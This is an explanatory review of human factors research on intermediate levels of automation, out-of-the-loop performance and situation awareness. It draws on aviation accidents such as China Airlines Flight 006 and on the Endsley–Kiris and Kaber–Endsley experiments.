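# Intermediate levels of automation and the lumberjack effect

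## What do "degree of automation" and "situation awareness" mean?

When a machine takes over part of a person's task, everyday results usually improve, but the person may lose track of what is happening and react slowly when the machine errs or stops. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technology, have examined this tradeoff since the 1970s in cockpits, control rooms and laboratory simulations. In the 1990s, some of them turned to intermediate levels of automation, between manual control and full automation, in which person and machine share the task. They hoped that sharing would keep people ready to step in. A related claim, the lumberjack effect, holds that more automation gives better results while the machine works and worse ones when it fails, just as a taller tree falls farther. To test either idea, researchers need to rank machines by how much they do (the degree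 of automation) and measure how much a person still understands about what is going on (situation awareness).

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP with 274 people aboard was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours out of Taipei and about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost thrust. Losing an outer engine makes an aircraft yaw and roll toward the dead engine, and pilots counter the pull mainly with the rudder. The 747's autopilot could move only the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft. It therefore turned the control wheel steadily further left. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), which reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorder, the wheel reached the autopilot's limit of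 about 23 degrees one minute after the engine flamed out.

From then on the aircraft rolled slowly to the right while the captain watched the falling airspeed. Sixty-seven seconds after the wheel had hit its limit, he disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down faster. By then the right wing was 64 degrees down. The 747 rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, and the captain did not steady it until about 9,500 feet. Two people suffered serious injuries.

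The autopilot worked satisfactorily when the crew used it again for the descent into San Francisco. The board named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to watch his flight instruments as the probable cause, with his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. By its account, he had left himself outside the "control loop" for 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Apart from airspeed, the only early sign of trouble in the cockpit was the turning control wheel, which was not part of his normal instrument scan, and his hands were not on it. He had more than 15,000 flying hours, and under his training manual he should have trimmed the rudder and taken manual control after the engine failure. The board also considered fatigue, since it was past two in the morning in Taipei, but found that the evidence did not support it as a cause.

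Later retellings changed the story. Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, gave the airline as Air China and the year as 1989, and described a pilot who did not know about the engine because the autopilot was compensating with the rudder until it failed. The captain did know about the engine, but not how much the autopilot was doing to mask its effect. That problem is harder to deal with than a breakdown because no component had to malfunction for it to happen.

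### Out of the loop

Kaber and Endsley use "out-of-the-loop performance" for the work of anyone whom automation has taken out of direct, real-time control: a supervisor who can overrule a controller, a monitor who waits for a critical event, or a person who only accepts or rejects what a computer proposes. They say such people miss changes they should have caught, trust the machine too much, lose awareness of the system's state, and forget how to do the job by hand. All four problems can cause harm in normal operation, but Kaber and Endsley expect more harm when the system fails.

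The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why two years before the flight. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mostly about process plants in which an automatic controller handles normal operation and a human operator takes over in abnormal conditions. She argued that designers of such plants tend to see the operator as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the controller and taking over when it goes wrong.

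Taking over from automation is hard because it requires skills that operators no longer practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. This timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform almost like a novice when taking over, at a moment when the process is probably misbehaving and needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant also fades, since people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

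The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly on an alarm has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

Monitoring the controller is difficult. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring, but someone must still notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that the designers installed the computer because it weighs more factors, faster and more precisely, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check in real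 time that it is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether its output looks acceptable.

Bainbridge also saw that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting against it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. The 747 case fits this description almost exactly. She concluded more generally that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts, and that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

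Earlier studies of skill and attention support the separate steps of this argument, but it includes no measurement of how large the combined effect is or whether it grows with the amount of automation. It also did not persuade every later designer to change their approach. Three decades later, the review *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies from three domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

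### Situation awareness

Researchers needed a definition of Bainbridge's "feel" for the process before they could measure it, and most of this literature uses the one Mica Endsley gave in 1988. She divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

The crew of Flight 006 lost situation awareness at each level. The captain did not perceive the bank angle, although the instrument that displayed it was right beside the airspeed indicator he was staring at. Once the aircraft was rolling over, he compared his attitude indicator with the first officer's and the standby, and all three agreed. The crew perceived these readings correctly but failed to comprehend them, concluding that the instruments had malfunctioned. They also failed at projection, because they did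 not foresee that the aircraft would keep rolling toward the dead engine once the autopilot could turn the wheel no further left.

Situation awareness is separate from the decision that follows it and from the skill of carrying that decision out, so a pilot can understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley cites her own review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992. Problems of situation awareness were a major causal factor in 88% of the accidents associated with human error. This percentage leaves out accidents with purely technical causes, and reviewers who already know how a flight ended may find lapses of awareness easy to see. The figure is better evidence that situation awareness matters in aviation than it is for any claim about automation.

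Endsley attributes the out-of-the-loop loss of awareness under automation to three changes: people monitor poorly and grow complacent, they get different feedback from the system, and they process information passively instead of actively. The captain, for example, lost feedback by not having hands on the wheel. The shift to passive processing matters most for intermediate automation, because it implies that giving a person part of the work could preserve awareness in a way that better displays might not.

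Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure awareness. While a participant works on a simulated task, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, asks questions about its current state, and compares the answers with what was true at that instant. In a simulated hospital ward, the experimenter might ask what a patient's blood pressure is, whether the patient is getting worse, and which limit the readings will cross next, with one question for each level of awareness.

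Kaber and Endsley used the technique with thirty university students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes moving toward the centre of a screen. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the task froze three times at random for SAGAT questions. In the other two, the automation handed the whole task back to the student three times, for a minute each time. Separating the trials kept the questions from disturbing the recovery, but it also meant that the study never measured a student's awareness and response to a failure at the same moment. A low SAGAT score is a reason to expect slow recovery but does not by itself demonstrate it.

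The technique can catch a loss of awareness before anything has gone wrong, and it does not depend on people's opinion of their own alertness. But it needs a task that an experimenter can stop, which largely confines it to simulators. Some researchers therefore infer awareness from errors, on the reasoning that an operator who overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it, or who follows the aid's wrong advice, presumably had a poor picture of the situation. This is reasonable but risks circularity, because if mishandling the aid's mistakes counts as low awareness, the two will go together by definition.

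### Levels and stages

The idea of degrees of automation began with research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of vehicles that carry cameras and mechanical arms to depths where divers cannot safely work. Computers were starting to take over parts of this work. In one experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt and dropping it in a box, then run the whole sequence with a single button. The operator could take back control at any time by pulling on a control stick. Such a system is neither fully manual nor fully autonomous, and Sheridan and Verplank described the range between the two with a scale of ten levels.

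Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made the ten-level version of the ladder standard in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. If the decision is which treatment a physician should choose, the physician works without assistance at level 1. The computer offers a full set of alternatives at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the physician approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the physician objects within a limited time. From level 7 it acts without waiting for the physician. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own program calls for a report at level 9. At level 10 it acts without involving the physician at all.

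The step from level 5 to level 6 is easy to miss on a list but makes a large difference in practice. If the physician is distracted, nothing happens at level 5 or below, but the treatment goes ahead at level 6 or above.

The ladder became far more influential than its creators intended, and Sheridan himself later expressed surprise at how seriously people took it. One limitation is that its rungs describe a decision. A monitor that sounds an alert when a patient's heart rate drops recommends nothing and treats no one, so it has no natural rung, although it certainly does work that a nurse would otherwise do. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by asking which step of the work a machine supports as well as how much of that step it performs. They distinguish four stages, and a hospital can automate any of them:

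- Acquiring information: a monitor alerts staff to abnormal symptoms.
- Analysing information: a program combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
- Selecting an action: a program recommends or chooses a treatment.
- Carrying the action out: an infusion pump delivers the drug.

Each stage has its own range of levels. A diagnostic program can rank five possible conditions or announce a single one. A pump can run at whatever rate a nurse sets, or adjust the dose by itself. The stages are also largely independent of one another. A fully automatic diagnosis can lead to a treatment that the physician chooses alone, and a diagnosis made entirely by the physician can trigger an automatic choice of treatment. (Endsley and Kaber drew up a ten-level list of their own, which assigns four similar functions to the person, the computer or both.)

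### Ranking systems by degree of automation

A system therefore has a profile of four levels, one for each stage, and the degree of automation is an attempt to rank these profiles. With everything else equal, the degree is higher if the level is higher, if the automation is at a later stage, or both. Each profile in the table lists the levels for alert, diagnosis, treatment choice and infusion pump, where 0 is manual, 1 is low and 2 is high.

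| What differs | System A | System B | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | Suggests several diagnoses (2, 1, 0, 0) | Gives one diagnosis (2, 2, 0, 0) | B |
| Stage only | Gives one diagnosis (2, 2, 0, 0) | Also chooses the treatment (2, 2, 2, 0) | B |
| Both, in the same direction | Suggests several diagnoses (2, 1, 0, 0) | Gives one diagnosis and chooses the treatment (2, 2, 2, 0) | B |
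| Both, in opposite directions | Gives one diagnosis (2, 2, 0, 0) | Leaves diagnosis to the physician and lists treatments (2, 0, 1, 0) | No answer |

In the top three rows, system B does everything system A does and more, so B is clearly more automated. In the bottom row, A automates diagnosis more and B automates treatment more. Adding up the numbers gives A a total of 4 and B a total of 3, but if choosing a treatment counts three times as much as the other stages, A still has 4 and B has 5. Ranking the two would require measuring stages and levels in a common unit, and no one has shown how to do that. A study comparing two systems like these could show which one people handled better, but not whether the result favours more automation or less.

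Even when two systems can be ranked, the ranking rests partly on convention. For example, a machine that only selects treatments is not inherently more automated than one that only diagnoses. Researchers accept the rule about later stages largely because the systems they study that automate a late stage normally automate the earlier ones too, as in the table. The ranking also shows only that B does more than A, not how much more, and the gap between neighbouring systems may be far wider in one experiment than in another.

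### Routine and failure performance

Researchers score a system's results twice, whatever its degree of automation. Routine performance is the joint result of person and machine while the automation works correctly, such as how quickly a ward identifies a deteriorating patient or how often it gives the right treatment. Because the score is joint, it can be excellent even when the person contributes almost nothing. In systems that people actually use, routine performance is nearly always better than unaided work, or the workload is lighter, because hospitals and airlines have little reason to install automation that offers neither benefit.

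Failure performance is how well the task gets done when the automation errs or stops. If an infusion pump goes dead, a nurse who has relied on it for months has to work out and deliver the dose by hand. Researchers call this narrower case return-to-manual performance, and it is relatively easy to study in a laboratory because the experimenter can switch the automation off. If a diagnostic program displays the wrong condition, the physician has to notice the error before they can recover from it. Flight 006 was a third type of failure, in which the automation worked as designed in circumstances its designers had not equipped it to handle. A person may cope well with one type and badly with another, so a finding about dead pumps may not apply to wrong diagnoses.

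A given amount of automation is worth having if the gain in routine performance exceeds the expected harm from failure, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it does. Better engineering lowers the probability. If the lumberjack claim is right, a higher degree of automation increases the harm each failure does. By Bainbridge's argument, greater reliability does too, because operators do not closely monitor a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time.

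## Does partial automation keep people more aware than full automation?

Bainbridge argued that people lose their picture of a process when they no longer work on it. If so, leaving them part of the work should preserve some of that picture. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They had an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make a decision, take over varying amounts of a navigation task and then fail, and they looked at how people coped. People who had shared the task with the system understood the situation better than people who had handed it over, but worse than people who had done everything themselves. Researchers still cite the article as evidence that partial automation protects awareness.

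### Five ways to share a navigation task

The task was to choose routes for a car. Endsley and Kiris compared five conditions, which differed in who chose the route and who carried out the choice. The last column of the table gives the closest level on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

| Condition | The expert system | The person | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Does nothing | Chooses and acts | 1 |
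| Decision support | Recommends a route | Chooses and acts | 4 |
| Consensual AI | Chooses, and acts once the person agrees | Agrees or refuses | 5 |
| Monitored AI | Chooses, and acts unless the person objects | Can veto | 6 |
| Full automation | Chooses and acts | Watches | 10 |

At the time, "consensual AI" meant an expert system that needs a person's consent, and "monitored AI" meant one that a person can veto. The system picks a route in all four automated conditions, so the experiment does not test aids that only gather or analyse information.

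The partial automation conditions give people quite different jobs. By the definition Kaber and Endsley gave two years later, a person who only accepts or rejects a computer's choices is already out of the loop, and this includes people in the consent and veto conditions. Decision support is the only condition in which the system helps and the person still makes the decision.

After a period of normal operation the expert system broke down, and participants had to choose a route without it. Endsley and Kiris timed that decision, tested situation awareness with SAGAT-style questions, and asked participants to rate their workload. Because the breakdown was complete, the experiment measured return-to-manual performance, not whether participants could catch the system giving bad advice.

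### What happened when the system failed

Participants took longer to decide after the failure in the conditions where their awareness had been lower. Awareness was highest under manual control, lowest under full automation, and in between in the intermediate conditions. The loss of awareness was in comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels. Participants who had worked with the expert system could report the basic facts of the situation about as well as those who had not, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the choice of route.

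The meta-analysis behind the lumberjack claim later converted these results into Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite order to +1 for the same order. Here it compares the five conditions ranked by degree of automation with the same five ranked by outcome. Tau was −0.84 for performance after the failure and for situation awareness, so both got worse as automation increased. It was 0 for workload.

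The value −0.84 also contains some information about the intermediate conditions. Five conditions make ten pairs. If C pairs have the same order in both rankings, D pairs have the opposite order, and T pairs tie on the outcome, then

τ = (C − D) / √(10 × (10 − T)).

Three conditions that share a rank produce three tied pairs. If the other seven pairs all favour the less automated condition, τ = −7/√70, which is −0.84. No other number of ties among five conditions gives this value. Since awareness was best under manual control and worst under full automation, the three tied conditions must be the intermediate ones. The same reading fits the decision times. On this coding, whether the person chose with advice, gave consent or held a veto made no clear difference.

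Tau uses only ranks, so it would be the same whether people under full automation had needed a few per cent longer than those in the other conditions or twice as long. It also does not show which differences between conditions would be statistically significant. It can support an ordering of the conditions, but not a claim about what share of the problem intermediate automation removed.

Summaries nevertheless usually overstate the finding. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of flight-deck automation, cites it as proof that a moderate degree of automation can make up for the awareness lost under full automation. But the intermediate conditions recovered only part of that loss. If only awareness at the moment of failure mattered, the experiment would favour no automation.

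The comparison with manual control also favors the manual condition. People working by hand had no system to lose, so during the "failure" they made another route decision just as they had before. Everyone else had to absorb a surprise and change how they worked, which takes time even for someone who fully understands the situation. The disruption also grew with the level of automation, because people lose only a suggestion when decision support fails but must take over the whole job when full automation fails. Some of the extra decision time probably reflects this changeover and would have appeared even if awareness had been equal. The awareness scores do not have this problem, so they are better evidence that sharing a task helps.

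### No saving in workload

People who did less did not report a lower workload, which is less surprising in light of other research from the same period. In her 2000 talk, Endsley cited findings that pilots reported the same or a higher workload in critical phases of flight with automation, that people who only monitored a system rated their workload as high, and that switching automation on at a busy moment added work. Watching a machine and deciding whether to agree with it both take effort.

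The flat workload ratings also suggest that workload doesn't explain the loss of awareness. Participants under full automation did not report far less work, which might have left them bored or inattentive, or far more, which might have left them too busy to think.

It also limits what the experiment can contribute to the lumberjack claim, which is about both a gain and a loss. The meta-analysis took no routine performance score from Endsley and Kiris, and workload did not change, so their evidence covers the loss from automation but includes no measured benefit.

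### Why awareness fell

Endsley and Kiris considered Endsley's three causes of lost awareness (vigilance and complacency problems, changed feedback, and passive processing). They separately considered loss of skill, which would slow recovery even in someone who understood the situation.

Loss of vigilance and complacency are different failings, though they are often mentioned together. Vigilance fails when someone who is trying to watch misses an event, usually after watching for a long time. Kaber and Endsley point out that a monitor can have too little to do and too much to look at, since automation removes the control work and adds indicators to check. Complacency comes from trust, and tends to develop when a machine has been highly reliable. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a research review by the American non-profit MITRE, uses the definition from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System,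 which collects confidential incident reports: a self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed at Detroit, killing all but one person on board, after its crew tried to take off with the flaps and slats wrongly set. They had not checked the settings themselves and were relying on an automatic warning, which failed.

Passive processing can occur even when automation removes no feedback. Kaber and Endsley describe a passive information processor as someone who observes what another controller, human or machine, does and agrees or disagrees with it. Such a person scans the same displays as an active operator but does not plan, choose between responses or carry them out. On this account, people come to understand a situation largely because they have to make decisions about it, and someone who never has to decide will collect facts without connecting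 them.

### The case for passive processing

From the pattern in the awareness scores, Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. People who stop paying attention, through fatigue or misplaced trust, should miss information and score lower on perception. In this experiment, perception scores held steady while comprehension scores fell, as one would expect from people who looked at the displays but did not work through what they saw. Lost feedback is also an unlikely cause, because choosing a route from displayed information involves no control wheel or engine vibration for automation to take away.

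The inference is reasonable, but it relies on a failure to find a difference. Single experiments in this field have limited statistical power, so a modest loss of perception could have gone undetected. The simple factual questions may also have been too easy to reveal one.

Complacency is harder to rule out than the argument implies. A person who trusts an expert system may still read the traffic and distance figures but see no reason to weigh them, because the system is doing that. Their perception would be intact but their comprehension poor, which is the pattern Endsley and Kiris found. In that case, passive processing is how a complacent person handles information, so the two explanations don't compete.

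The design also gave complacency and lapses in vigilance little chance to affect performance. The exposure was short, so attention had little time to fade. According to Kaber and Endsley, complacency mainly causes people to detect failures late or control the process less accurately. But people notice a complete breakdown even if they aren't monitoring closely. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people were more likely to overlook failures of consistently reliable automation when they had other tasks at the same time, but not when monitoring was their only job. Participants who only have to pick a route are in much the same position as people who only monitor, who rarely show complacency.

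The tie between the intermediate conditions is hard to explain on the passive-processing account. If making the decision maintains understanding, people with decision support, who still chose the route, should have understood more than people who only had a veto. The coding in the meta-analysis gives both groups the same rank. Endsley and Kiris could reply that a recommendation leaves the person much less thinking to do, so choosing with advice is closer to consenting than it sounds. The experiment may also have been too small to separate neighbouring conditions. Both replies are plausible, but they weaken the idea that awareness rises steadily with the person's share of the work.

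The five conditions cannot settle the matter, because moving from one to the next changes several things at once: how much the person decides, how much they have reason to trust, and how much they must take over. A cleaner test would seat two people at identical displays and have one choose routes while the other watched. The watcher would have the same feedback and no machine to trust, so a gap in comprehension would have to come mainly from not deciding. Endsley and Kiris had no such group. (Memory research has a related finding, that people remember answers they produce better than answers they read.)

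### Beyond a simple task

Incident reports from actual flying suggest that failures of perception matter more than this experiment implies. Debra Jones and Endsley classified the awareness errors in 143 incidents reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System between January 1986 and May 1992, in an analysis included in MITRE's review. Most of the errors were failures to perceive something, commonly because available information was not monitored. The incidents were not all about automation, and a missed reading is easier to recognise and report afterwards than a poor understanding. Still, pilots have a radio, a checklist and another crew member competing for their attention, unlike laboratory participants. Endsley and Kiris showed that comprehension can suffer when monitoring is adequate, but they did not show that monitoring usually is adequate.

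An accident in the year their article appeared involved nearly all the suspected causes. In December 1995, a highly experienced crew flying a Boeing 757 from Miami to Cali, Colombia, accepted a late change of runway and approach. In Endsley's reconstruction, they meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo and entered "R" into the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along a programmed route. R stood for a different beacon in its database, one near Bogotá. The aircraft banked left, away from Cali, and more than a minute passed before the crew noticed. They spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened, turned back towards their course, and kept descending until the aircraft hit a mountain.

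Endsley attributes the late discovery to the crew's trust in the system and their preoccupation with other tasks, and the long confusion afterwards to a loss of comprehension. She notes that the crew were aware of their altitude but gave no indication of knowing how close the terrain was, which resembles the split between perception and comprehension in the navigation experiment. But the display had also changed what the crew could see. It showed the sideways path as a clear line and did not show the height of the ground, so a better display might have helped them as much as a more active role. Studying an accident cannot separate these causes, and the navigation experiment separated them only in part, in a setting where two of them were unlikely to appear.

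Choosing a route for a car is also a forgiving task. Unlike on Flight 006, the situation does not get out of control while the person thinks, and a slow decision does little harm. The ranking of the intermediate conditions may change in faster tasks, and later experiments with ten levels of automation, including the one in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), produced less orderly results.

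A short experiment cannot measure skill loss, because the decay that worried Bainbridge takes years. Participants who have just learned a task and then automate it for one session have no time to forget it. At most, they get less practice than people working by hand, which might slow their first unaided decision. If skills do fade over months of use, the experiment understates the harm of full automation. It may also overstate how well partial automation protects people, because a pilot or nurse who approves recommendations for years can stay fairly aware of the situation and still lose the ability to act on it.

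## Which parts of a task should the person keep?

The expert system in the navigation experiment always picked a route, so Endsley and Kiris could not test a computer that helped only with the steps before or after the choice. Endsley took up that question in the late 1990s with David Kaber, an industrial engineer. They split a task into four functions and compared ten ways of sharing them between a person and a computer. Output rose most when the computer helped to carry out actions. People understood the situation best when the computer chose the actions or helped to choose them. This held even under full automation, nearly the opposite of what the navigation experiment had found.

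### Ten ways to divide four functions

Kaber and Endsley wanted a scheme that would fit flying, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and the remote control of robots. People in all these jobs pursue several goals at once, have several tasks competing for their attention, and have little time. The jobs also share four functions:

- Monitoring: scanning displays to see what state the system is in.
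- Generating: coming up with options or strategies for reaching the goals.
- Selecting: deciding on one option.
- Implementing: carrying out the chosen option.

Parasuraman and colleagues later divided tasks into four slightly different stages. They separated gathering information from analysing it, whereas Endsley and Kaber mostly treat both as monitoring. They also treated choosing an action as one stage, which Endsley and Kaber split into listing the options and choosing one. Separating these two steps is useful because a computer can list treatments for a physician without choosing one, or choose from a list the physician wrote.

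The person, the computer or both can perform each function, which makes 81 possible arrangements. Endsley and Kaber picked ten.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
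| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

At the Action Support level, the computer helps carry out a step that the person has chosen. Under Batch Processing, the person chooses a series of steps and queues them for the computer to carry out. In a Rigid System, the computer draws up the options and the person can only pick from them. Under Supervisory Control, unlike Full Automation, a person still watches and can step in.

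Three of the nine steps between levels do not clearly increase the degree of automation, although the levels are numbered as if they were ranked that way. From level 3 to level 4, the computer starts to help with generating options but does less of the implementing. From level 6 to level 7, it takes over generating options but no longer helps select one. From level 7 to level 8, it takes over selecting but shares the generating again. It is hard to say which level in each pair is more automated, just as it is hard to say whether a hospital system that automates diagnosis is more automated than one that automates treatment. Anyone who wants to plot results against the degree of automation has to decide the order of these levels first.

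Comparing levels that differ in a single function is more informative. Decision Support, Blended Decision Making and Automated Decision Making differ only in who selects the option. Action Support and Shared Control differ only in whether the computer helps to generate options. If results differ between such levels, the function that changed is the likely reason. The navigation experiment had no comparisons as clean as these.

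### The box game

Kaber and Endsley compared the ten levels with their box-clearing game, adapted from an earlier one by Tulga and Sheridan. The boxes differed in size and speed, and they could collide. Students earned rewards for clearing boxes and were penalized for each one that expired, meaning that it reached its deadline at the centre of the screen. A half-cleared box earned nothing. There were always more boxes than anyone could clear, so students had to plan which ones to give up.

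The experiment produced little data on each of the ten levels. Thirty students each played two trials with failures and two with SAGAT freezes, which makes 60 trials of each kind, or six per level if Kaber and Endsley spread them evenly. No student can have played at more than four of the ten levels, so a difference between two levels is partly a difference between people. The failures were also unusually frequent, since a pilot or plant operator may go years without a comparable breakdown. During the failure trials, the students spent three minutes out of every ten in manual control, and after the first minute or two of manual control they probably expected another failure.

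### Help with doing and help with deciding

Kaber and Endsley scored routine performance as the number of boxes a student dealt with and the number that expired. Students dealt with the most boxes under Action Support and Batch Processing, where the computer helped with implementing and left the planning to them. They did considerably better at these levels than under Manual Control, and better than at levels where the computer also helped with planning.

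Help with implementing is useful because clearing a box takes time but no judgement, and the student does not need to check the computer's work before moving on to the next one.

Students did worse, however, when they and the computer generated options together. They dealt with fewer boxes under Shared Control, Decision Support, Blended Decision Making and Automated Decision Making than at levels 2 and 3, where they did all the planning alone. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber's fuller 1999 article on a thirty-person experiment with the same functions, reports that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

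In the 1997 paper, Kaber and Endsley suggested that generating strategies may have overloaded the students. That cannot be the whole reason, since students at levels 2 and 3 generated all the strategies themselves and did better. The extra load more likely came from combining their own ideas with the computer's. A student who receives a list of suggestions has to read it, compare it with their own plan and settle any disagreement while the boxes keep moving. A student who plans alone or leaves the planning to the computer skips these steps.

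Output depended little on who did the selecting. Results did not differ significantly among Decision Support, Blended Decision Making and Automated Decision Making, or between a Rigid System and Supervisory Control. The levels within each of these groups differ only in who selects. With six trials per level, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and the 1999 article mentions a slight improvement when the computer selected.

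Different levels did best at preventing boxes from expiring. Boxes expired most often under Manual Control and less often as automation increased, with the fewest expiring under a Rigid System and Automated Decision Making. Automated Decision Making therefore did relatively poorly on boxes dealt with but very well on boxes missed. The levels can rank differently on the two scores because boxes could also be lost in collisions, and because a student in a hurry may clear the easy boxes and let an awkward one expire. Which score matters more depends on the job. A warehouse manager might care most about how many orders ship, while an air traffic controller cannot make up for a missed aircraft by handling ten others well.

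Kaber and Endsley credited the drop in expirations to joint planning by person and computer at the upper intermediate levels. But a Rigid System, where the computer generates all the options, did about as well as Automated Decision Making, where both generate them. It is safer to conclude that fewer boxes expire when the computer does at least some of the planning.

### Recovering from a failure

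Students recovered better when they still did part of the implementing, for example by choosing targets one at a time instead of lining them up for the computer. According to the 1999 article, people benefit most from automating implementing, but only in normal conditions, and taking them out of it harms their recovery if the system fails.

Students recovered worst after working with Batch Processing and Automated Decision Making, taking longer to regain control and then dealing with fewer boxes by hand. Both levels let them queue targets in advance, and Kaber and Endsley reasoned that students who were planning ahead paid less attention to what was happening at the time, including whether the computer had stopped.

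This explanation is more specific than saying that people recovered badly because they had stopped doing the implementing. The computer also did all the implementing under Decision Support, a Rigid System, Supervisory Control and Full Automation, so if that alone slowed people down, students at those levels should have recovered just as badly. Kaber and Endsley did not single out those levels. Someone with a queue has to abandon a plan as well as take over a task, and the plan may not suit a situation in which they have to clear every box by hand.

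The same results don't fit well with the idea that failure performance falls steadily as automation increases. Batch Processing is third from the bottom of the list but was among the worst levels to recover from, while Full Automation was not. Students under Full Automation had no queue to distract them and nothing to do but watch, in a game where the automation failed every few minutes.

Action Support was one of the two best levels for output, and the student was still involved in the work when the computer dropped out. A designer who cared only about these two results would have the computer help the person with each action and do nothing more.

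### Who understood the game best

The awareness results support a different answer. SAGAT scores for perception and projection did not differ significantly between levels of automation. Comprehension here meant understanding which boxes had priority and what had already been completed. Students did better on it under Blended Decision Making, Automated Decision Making, Supervisory Control and Full Automation (levels 6, 8, 9 and 10) than at every other level, including Manual Control.

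This conflicts with the usual summary of the research, in which intermediate levels keep people aware and full automation does not. Full Automation was among the best levels for comprehension, while Manual Control, Action Support and Batch Processing were among the worst. The difference in the navigation experiment was also in comprehension, but there manual control was best and full automation worst.

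The result is harder to dismiss because it holds between levels that differ only in whether the computer selects or helps to select. Comprehension was better under Blended and Automated Decision Making than under Decision Support, and better under Supervisory Control than in a Rigid System. Comprehension was poor at every level where the person selected alone.

Kaber and Endsley attributed this to task load. At the levels with poor comprehension, students had to generate strategies as well as select and monitor, which may have left them too little time to look at the boxes. The 1999 article supports the general idea, since workload was lower and awareness higher when the computer did the selecting.

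Two results do not fit the explanation well. If students had been too busy to look at the boxes, their perception scores should have suffered, but those scores did not differ significantly. Students using a Rigid System also understood the game poorly, although the computer generated all their options. Having to choose repeatedly and in a hurry seems to be enough on its own to interfere with understanding.

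The result conflicts with the theory of passive processing, which Endsley and Kiris had favoured two years earlier. That theory implies that students who watched a computer decide should have understood less. Time pressure is the most likely explanation for the conflict between the experiments. In the navigation experiment, nothing moved while a participant thought about a route, so making the decision could only add to their understanding. In the box game, a student comparing two boxes was not looking at the rest. Deciding may help comprehension when there is time to think and hurt it when there is not. Neither experiment varied the pace, so testing this would require running the same game at a slow and a fast pace.

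The box game may also have overstated how well the people who only watched understood it. A ten-minute trial is too short for Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention to apply. And if a program consistently clears the most urgent box first, viewers can learn which box is most urgent from its choices, so a high score may reflect those choices more than the viewer's own grasp of the game.

The results are averages from separate trials, but they do not support the assumption that a level of automation that protects awareness also protects recovery. Researchers measure awareness largely because they expect aware people to cope better when automation fails. Yet Automated Decision Making gave some of the best comprehension and some of the worst recovery, while students under Action Support understood the game relatively poorly and were among those who recovered well.

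Kaber and Endsley nevertheless presented the experiment as a success for intermediate levels, and they expected similar benefits in foundries, nuclear power plants and petrochemical refineries. Their table classes eight of the ten levels as intermediate, so if the best level on some measure were drawn at random, it would be intermediate four times out of five. The claim that intermediate levels improved performance is true, but it refers to Action Support on one measure and Automated Decision Making on another, and a designer cannot build both at once.

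### Adding a second task

Plant operators and pilots usually have more than one task. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) gave participants a dynamic control task and a gauge to monitor. They also used adaptive automation, which switches control between person and machine over time. The automation ran the main task for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and participants controlled it manually for the rest. Kaber and Endsley compared these arrangements with fully manual and fully automated control.

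Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, appears to describe the same experiment and gives more detail about the design. Thirty people took part, and the five levels of automation were Batch Processing, Shared Control, Blended Decision Making, Supervisory Control and Full Automation.

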